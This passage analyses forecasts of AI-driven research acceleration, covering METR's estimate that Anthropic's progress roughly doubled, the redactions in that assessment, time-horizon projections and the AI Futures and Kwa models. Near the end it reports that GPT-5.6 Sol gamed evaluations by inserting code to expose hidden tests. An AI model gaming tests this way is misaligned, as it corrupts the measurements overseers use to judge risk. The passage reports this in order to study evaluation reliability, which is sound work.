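In a horizon projection, the fit window changes the date at which a model is projected to reach the target. For a threshold defined as a speed-up in AI progress, the slope of the trend has to reach the target, so the fit window can also change whether the threshold is judged to have been met already.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's line, which is about five months of progress at the earlier pace. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, treats the jump as a single data point that an unusually large rise in training compute might explain. Suppose the jump was a one-off and the underlying pace stayed at 13.6 points a year. The table shows the ratio a forecaster would still find in mid-October 2026 by fitting a separate line to evenly spaced models after each break date.

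| Break date | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1.2 |
| April 2025 | 1.4 |
| October 2025 | 1.6 |
| January 2026 | 1.7 |
| Just after Mythos Preview | 1.0 |

More data would eventually distinguish the jump from a lasting change of pace. With the break fixed at October 2025, the apparent ratio would fall to 1.2 by October 2027 after a jump, whereas it would stay high if the change were lasting. But a company that wants early warning can't wait that long, and estimates from short windows are noisy. If models scatter around the line by 1.5 points, eight evenly spaced models over a year give a 95 percent margin of about ±0.23 on the ratio. Four models over six months give about ±0.58, even if the earlier slope is known exactly.

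Even an accurate average can also leave it unclear when, or whether, the pace crossed the threshold. Suppose Anthropic's pace averaged 1.9 times the old one between October 2025 and October 2026. If it jumped to 1.9 at the start and stayed there, it never reached 2 during that period. If it rose steadily from 1, it passed 2 around the end of April 2026 and reached 2.8 by October.

### What METR found at Anthropic

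METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from the company's scores, records and explanations.

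The ratio of 1.9 has a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is good evidence of a speed-up since October 2025 but not of a doubling. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the ratio is at least 2 is roughly 40 percent. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to fit.

METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews, surveys and evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

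The public can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, thezvi reports, and the redactions removed its analysis of possible bottlenecks. They also took out most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

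The 80 percent figure therefore rests mostly on METR's judgement, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where the redactions mattered, so its judgement is more informative than an unexplained figure from the company.

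### How the ratio changes with the method

| Method | Ratio | Earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
| Without the newest internal models | about 1.7 | 20 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |

The 1.7 figure comes from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, the card did not include the newest unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. They fall at the end of the fit window, where points influence the slope most. They are also evidence against a one-off jump at Mythos, because after such a jump new models should have pulled the ratio down.

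Including internal models is right for a threshold about a company's own research, but the result then depends on how those models are dated. METR used the day on which most Anthropic employees got access. If someone instead dated the older models by public release and the newest by internal access, and release typically came two months after internal access, a gain that took 14 months would seem to have taken 12. Correcting the dates would lower a ratio of 1.9 to about 1.6.

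Adding other developers' models cuts the ratio to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the measured speed-up an error. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so a comparison with rivals could hide real progress.

The choice of benchmarks matters for a similar reason. In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's lag in mathematics might be narrowing. An index can rise quickly while a company fixes a weakness, but that source of growth ends once the weakness is fixed.

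The widest range in the table comes from varying the assumed scale of the index. A rise from 80 to 90 percent on a benchmark is a small gain in ability if the remaining tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, and a large gain if they are much harder. Benchmark scores are good evidence of which tasks are harder, but much weaker evidence of how much harder they are. Different assumptions about this stretch or compress the top of the index, where the newest models are. If each point gained since October 2025 represented only two thirds as much ability as an earlier point, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.3. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so choosing 1.9 over 1.3 or 2.5 depends partly on an assumption that can't be tested with the scores.

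The earlier slope can be wrong too. METR has cautioned that progress before the break may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 percent faster than the measured one, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6. Anthropic's policy partly guards against a slow baseline by also requiring a comparison with its fastest earlier pace. Conversely, if AI had already raised the pace by 10 percent before October 2025, the ratio to research without AI would be 2.1.

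### Anthropic's own estimates in 2026

Anthropic published several kinds of figures in 2026, and they don't form a single series. Its February risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that the company had not reached the threshold, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It criticised the survey's size and framing, and said the argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

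In April, Anthropic reported that staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers in the second quarter produced eight times as much code per day, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain. By October, staff using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive, but METR gave the polls little weight.

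Even accurate productivity figures would not translate directly into the pace of progress. For example, AI might speed up only half of a research cycle, with the other half spent waiting for training runs.

| Speed-up of the work | Speed-up of the whole cycle |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 times | 1.8 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times |

In this example, tripling the productivity gain barely changes the overall pace, and the company's pace doubles only if productivity is unlimited. Researchers can speed up progress further by finding ideas that need fewer or shorter runs. One researcher told METR that AI help had led people to try experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to set up.

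In the public version of the August risk report, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic credited AI with a significant speed-up, but less than a doubling. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy. The private version gave a central estimate of the ratio just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

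According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The criticism is fair. An estimate of 1.97 is compatible with both "less than 2" and "about 2, with doubt in both directions", but an outsider could have learned only from the second that the company might already have crossed the threshold.

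According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times, about six weeks before METR's report. The Haiku 5.5 card later gave 1.7, and METR then gave 1.9. A line through these three figures would be poor evidence that the pace was rising very rapidly, because the first is a minimum and the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models to the data.

### Automation, catching up or spending

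Because Anthropic's policy also requires a plausible case that automation accounts for much of the doubling, the cause of the speed-up affects the verdict.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic was catching up. When Epoch AI found faster progress across the industry from 2024, nostalgebraist argues, most of it was a speed-up at OpenAI as reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's own trend did not bend until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, about a year apart, and reinforcement learning on a large scale could explain both changes.

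A made-up example shows how this could produce a high ratio for Anthropic and a lower one for the industry. Suppose OpenAI's pace rose from 10 index points a year to 20 in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from 12 to 24 in late 2025. Anthropic's ratio is 2. But if OpenAI set the industry's pace before late 2025 and Anthropic set it afterwards, the industry's pace rose only from 20 to 24, a ratio of 1.2. METR's ratio of 1.4 with all developers included fits this pattern fairly well.

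METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic's figures on automation support this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a company index in which AI "leads" a piece of work if it completes most of it from a high-level instruction under human oversight. Claude led less than 1 percent of the measured work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. AI working largely by itself therefore can't have caused a change of slope in October 2025, though AI assistance to researchers might have contributed.

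Why the fast pace continued is harder to explain. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. That argument is weakened by OpenAI's faster slope, which also lasted, at a time when coding agents were much less capable. But for catching up to explain Anthropic's speed-up, Anthropic would have to have been slow to scale up the new kind of training, because it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its trend changed. A mix of causes is more plausible than either alone, with new training methods important at the start and AI assistance contributing more as 2026 went on.

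METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but others point to spending as a possible cause. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, which pays for more computing power. Fast growth in spending does not by itself raise the ratio, because if training compute grew just as fast before October 2025, the earlier slope already includes its effect.

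That rules out the simplest version of the spending explanation, but spending on people, data or experiments remains a possible explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Spending on AI agents is harder to classify. Business Today reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August. Their work counts as automation under the policy, but if each further gain requires many more agents, the speed-up may last only as long as the budget keeps growing.

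As a partial comparison, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index was rising at a steady rate. If AI assistance alone could double a company's pace, other companies with their own leading models should probably speed up somewhat too. However, Google DeepMind's chief later credited AI-assisted development for recent gains, and a gradual speed-up could easily go unnoticed in an index for several months. The steady index is therefore evidence against a sudden industry-wide speed-up, but not against a real one at Anthropic.

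### Whether Anthropic has crossed the line

According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

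Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, responded that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to tell by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report on how Anthropic measured up to its own policy.

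Whether Anthropic has reached a doubling depends partly on which baseline pace the policy refers to. If the overall ratio is 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2, and AI raised it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of 1.67. On these figures, Anthropic has doubled its historical pace but not the pace it would have today without AI. With an overall ratio of 3, the top of METR's range, and the same 80 percent share, AI's factor is 2.1, so the pace has at least doubled against either baseline.

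The policy also lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. If the pace is still rising, a measured ratio slightly below 2 is therefore compatible with its 10 November announcement that it had met the threshold.

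## Combining the choices and reporting a range of dates

A company deciding when to start securing its models needs one range of dates rather than a separate date for each method. In the running example, the choices of fit window, success rate and curve can together put the one-month horizon anywhere from November 2026 to October 2029. Reporting those two dates as the range would be misleading, because they are answers to different questions and the first has already passed.

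### A procedure

1. Fix the target before calculating any date. That means the threshold, the task length that stands for it, the success rate, and whether the length is in a newcomer's time or an experienced insider's. Someone who sees the dates first can easily settle on the target that gives the expected answer.
2. Calculate a base date, taking the starting horizon and the doubling time from the same task suite.
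3. Change one choice at a time and record how far the date moves.
4. Change the choices together, leaving out combinations that contradict each other.
5. Compare the results with models released after the forecast, and give less weight to combinations that missed.
6. Publish the range with the assumptions behind it.

The table shows the third step for the running example, whose base date is 6 September 2027.

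| Choice | Options compared | Projected dates | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between benchmarks and real work | none, or a gap of 33 that keeps growing | September 2027 to March 2032 | 54 months |
| Target | one week to one year | December 2026 to December 2028 | 24 months |
| Fit window | 2024 onward to 2019 onward | February 2027 to July 2028 | 18 months |
| Success rate | 50 percent, or 80 percent with a ratio of 5 | September 2027 to July 2028 | 10 months |
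| Starting horizon | the two ends of Opus 4.5's interval | April 2027 to January 2028 | 9 months |
| Task suite | TH1.1 or TH1 | September 2027 to March 2028 | 6 months |
| Curve | each doubling 10 percent shorter, or constant | May to September 2027 | 4 months |

The ranking depends on which options a forecaster considers reasonable. For example, if a forecaster assumes the gap between benchmarks and real work is constant, the gap's effect falls from 54 months to 22 and the choice of target ranks first. The choice of curve ranks last only because a one-month horizon is near. For a one-year horizon, its effect is 11 months.

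More test results would narrow the date ranges in the rows for the fit window, the starting horizon and the curve, but not in the row for the target, which depends on what a company means by its threshold.

### Changing the choices together

The next table combines three of the choices. "Shrinking" means that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, starting from the doubling time in the first column.

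| Fit window | 50 percent, shrinking | 50 percent, constant | 80 percent, shrinking | 80 percent, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 onward (89 days) | November 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| 2023 onward (131 days) | May 2027 | September 2027 | October 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2019 onward (196 days) | February 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | October 2029 |

The dates in the full table span 35 months. But the success rate is part of the target, so a forecaster who fixes the target first uses only two of the columns, and the range narrows to 20 months at 50 percent success or 31 months at 80 percent.

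The choice of fit window limits the choice of curve, which narrows the range further. If each doubling is shorter than the last, the 196-day average since 2019 must be longer than the current doubling time, so a forecast with shrinking doublings should not start from it. The 89-day figure is short because horizons grew quickly after 2024. A forecaster who starts from it and adds shrinking doublings because growth has sped up counts the same evidence twice, and would need a separate reason to expect them, such as AI's help with research.

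Without those combinations, the range is February 2027 to July 2028 at 50 percent success and September 2027 to October 2029 at 80 percent.

Independent errors rarely reach their extremes together. Pairing the fast ends of METR's intervals for the doubling time and for Opus 4.5's horizon gives January 2027, and pairing the slow ends gives June 2028, a range of 18 months. But if the two errors are independent, the chance that both fall beyond their fast ends is 1 in 1,600. The usual way to combine independent errors is to square the two shifts in the date, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a range of late February 2027 to mid-March 2028, or 13 months.

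Some links between errors widen a range instead. If Opus 4.5's measured horizon is too high, the fitted line is too steep and the target looks too close. Both errors make the projected date too early. In the seven-model fit, moving Opus 4.5 from one end of its interval to the other shifts the date by about 12 months, compared with 9 when the doubling time stays fixed.

The effect of one choice can also depend on another. METR estimated a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1. With this 2024 window, using TH1 instead of TH1.1 makes the projected one-month date about four months later. The delay is about six months with the 2023 window and one month with the 2019 window, so a single figure for the effect of the task suite would hide how much it varies.

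A fair report in January 2026 would have given September 2027 as the date for a public model that succeeds at half of month-long software tasks, with a range from February 2027 to July 2028. It would have added that the range assumes TH1.1's tasks and constant doubling times, and does not account for messier work inside a company. The range is not a 95 percent interval, because its ends come from two defensible fit windows and have no calculated probability.

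### Starting again from TH2

The fastest combination projected the one-month horizon for 22 November 2026, two days after Kinniment and colleagues published METR's TH2 results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. That is about a quarter of the one-month target, so the projected date was too early.

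A new projection can start from the same reading. If a work week is 40 hours, the one-month target is 2.06 doublings away, which would take 226 days at TH2's rate of 3.6 months per doubling. OpenAI published its safety classification of the model on 1 September 2026. If that day is used as a stand-in for the release date, the projection reaches the one-month horizon in mid-April 2027. If the model was actually released a month later, the projected date also moves a month later.

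The starting model has already reached a one-week target, so the next table gives dates only for targets it has not reached. The 80 percent columns use the ratio of 5 from earlier suites, and that ratio may not hold on TH2.

| Target | 50 percent, constant | 50 percent, shrinking | 80 percent, constant | 80 percent, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | April 2027 | April 2027 | December 2027 | October 2027 |
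| Three months | October 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 | January 2028 |
| One year | May 2028 | January 2028 | January 2029 | May 2028 |

Only two doublings remain before a one-month horizon at 50 percent success, so the shape of the curve moves the date by 12 days. The starting horizon now matters most. If the true horizon is half or twice the reported one, the date moves by 110 days. If the doubling time has the same proportional uncertainty as it did on TH1.1, the date moves by about 40 to 50 days. Combining the two as independent errors gives a range from late December 2026 to mid-August 2027.

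The reading is second-hand and rounded. Rounding alone matters little, since a reading of 35 or 45 hours would shift the date by about three weeks. A forecaster who has METR's exact horizon and interval for the model should use those instead.

### How METR's model reports project forward

METR has used projections like these to judge whether an AI company could soon reach a dangerous level of ability. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR concluded that "further incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks through automated AI research. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5, which was only about 0.6 of a doubling on the original suite.

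In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which covered a period of six months, METR acknowledged that this kind of definition is circular. A forecast is meant to estimate the size of future improvements, so a conclusion that applies only to small improvements doesn't answer the main question.

METR's danger level for AI research was AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or that otherwise sets off very rapid progress. METR did not say what time horizon would correspond to that level. It projected how long a horizon OpenAI's models might have by April 2026, then argued that this would still be too short to reach that level.

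The projection went as follows:

1. METR repeatedly resampled its time-horizon data. Each sample gave both a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a starting horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the calculation preserved the link between the two.
2. It moved the starting date back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before release.
3. It extended each sample's trend forward.
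4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, and extending the trend to April 2026 gave 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR believed that most other reasonable ways of extending the trend would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound. In the running example, the same 60-day allowance for internal use would bring the date forward from 6 September 2027 to 8 July 2027.

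METR then had to relate a 20-hour horizon to a tenfold speed-up. It expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks and people would have to check the agents' work. If checking takes a tenth as long as writing the code by hand, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold even when the agent writes instantly, and METR thought checking often takes longer than that. It also noted that agents usually do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. This is a good argument against a tenfold speed-up but would be a poor one against Anthropic's threshold, which requires only a doubling in the pace of progress.

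In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a measured horizon of at least 16 hours, above the percentile of 13 hours and 25 minutes. The forecast was only for OpenAI's models, and METR measured Mythos on a different suite, so this result doesn't refute it. But the percentile would have been too low as a limit for the whole industry over the forecast period. It covered uncertainty about the existing trend, and METR had warned that a break in that trend could make the projection very inaccurate.

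A projection can also be wrong because its starting value is wrong. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one case, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts. The last column extends each result from the report's date, 26 June, assuming the horizon doubles every 131 days.

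| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95 percent interval | Projected one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | November 2027 |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | December 2026 |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given | already passed |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not enable fully automated AI research. That was sensible, but this conclusion can't also count as evidence that the trend held, because METR used the trend to reach it.

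METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has since proposed a more direct method, which is to analyse how much AI automation is speeding up progress inside a company. This avoids guessing which time horizon would produce a given speed-up, but it requires access that most outsiders don't have.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, models how AI's help with research might change a trend rather than only extending the trend. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

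The model works roughly like this:

1. It relates METR's time horizons to effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. One parameter sets whether each further doubling of the horizon needs more or less of an increase than the last.
2. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The trend then gives the effective compute required to reach it.
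3. As AI automates more coding, algorithms improve faster. Effective compute then grows faster too, and the required level arrives sooner.
4. After the Automated Coder, a second part of the model covers research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to try. It projects the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research as a whole, and of more capable systems after that.

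METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing the parameter for the difficulty of successive doublings could move the projected date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that time horizons are defined well enough to determine the parameter. Naam also counts the group's recent updates among forecasts that overestimate how well AI handles real research, because they start from benchmark horizons.

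The project has revised its dates several times, and most of the changes can be traced to particular steps. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. A significant part of the delay came from the third step, because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

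Three months later, the projected dates moved earlier instead. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was that the doubling time of the time horizon assumed in the first step fell from 5.5 months to 4.

A simple projection gives a rough idea of how much that one change matters. Late 2029 was about 46 months from the start of 2026. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 reduces the wait to about 33 months, which moves the date to October 2028. This shift of about 13 months is about three quarters of Kokotajlo's revision. The real share could be quite different, because in the full model faster growth also means that AI helps with research sooner.

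In November 2026 the forecasters revised their dates again. As thezvi recounts, they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These milestones are harder than the Automated Coder, so the change since the spring is larger than comparing the years suggests.

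The biggest reason the forecasters gave was METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. They calculated that if this finding is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They had also expected benchmark trends to slow down, if anything, but the trends sped up, which Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance.

Doubling the pace of progress would not by itself move a forecast from 2030 to 2027. Suppose a forecaster's old median was mid-2030, about 43 months after METR's report. If progress stays at 1.9 times the pace that forecast assumed, the wait falls to about 23 months, which moves the date to around October 2028. Reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 requires an average of about three times the old pace, or a milestone that is closer than the forecaster thought.

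Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts both reasons for an earlier date. AI was already better at research than Davidson had realised, and it was improving faster. But Davidson is less sure that progress will continue to accelerate after AI automates the research, and breaks the feedback loop into three links:

- A more capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before.
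- More labour produces more research overall. A speed-up of about two times without faster growth in computing power counts against the view that a shortage of compute would already cancel the benefit. It could still do so later.
- More research produces a more capable AI. The evidence here is only slightly stronger, because some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning having made progress easier.

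Davidson finds the case for acceleration less convincing than the AI Futures Project does. thezvi also puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 percent, and asks whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's capability chart. That worry is reasonable, because if 43 months of work remained at the old pace, the wait would be 33 months with a ratio of 1.3 and 14 months with a ratio of 3, the two ends of METR's plausible range.

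### A model without a horizon trend

Kwa's note also offers an alternative that doesn't use time horizons at all. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and projects the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

Here f is the automated share, C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the algorithms, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises beyond that. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, so f can approach full automation but never reach it.

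The second equation gives the growth of S:

rate of growth in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f is one half, each remaining task gets twice as much human effort. α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help. A larger β means improvements become harder to find as the algorithms get better.

Kwa assumed that AI automated between 25 and 50 percent of the tasks in January 2026, that algorithms were becoming 5 times as efficient each year, and that computing power was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. The median simulation passed 99 percent automation in 2032. The assumptions are deliberately cautious, excluding accelerating horizons, full automation, and getting around a hard task by doing more easy ones.

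The result still depends heavily on guesses. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation requires a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range for v, and a 240-million-fold increase at the slow end. If effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), that would take 2.7 years at the fast end and 7.5 at the slow end. Kwa's simulations differ from this calculation because in them automation speeds up algorithmic progress and growth in compute later slows down.

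METR reports that v and β had the largest effects on the date. The simulations drew the main assumptions independently, so they may include combinations that would rarely occur. Kwa would have liked to test the model on earlier data, but AI automated too little research before 2025 for that to work. The exercise took about 15 hours, and Kwa advises against giving much weight to the exact date.

It is mainly useful as a check that doesn't depend on METR's horizon trend. The 2032 date can't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's dates, because 99 percent automation, an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher are different events. The estimate also predates most of the 2026 evidence on how much AI was speeding up research.

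### Signs of a weak projection

- The forecaster chose the fit window after noticing where the chart bends, and doesn't show the result for other starting years.
- The starting horizon is above the suite's ceiling, or depends on one disputed scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol has both problems if its cheating counts as success.
- There is only one curve, especially for a distant target. S-curves need particular care, since METR warns that small differences in data from the early, rising part can produce wildly different ceilings.
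- The inputs come from different scales, such as a TH2 horizon with a TH1.1 doubling time, or a target in an insider's working time with a starting horizon in a newcomer's.
- The range covers only the choice of test tasks, but the forecaster presents it as the uncertainty about the future.
- The date is for a public model, while the threshold concerns models that a company uses internally.
- The forecast names no result that would count against it. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast avoided this by giving percentiles, which is how Cotra could tell within weeks, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), that it had been too conservative.
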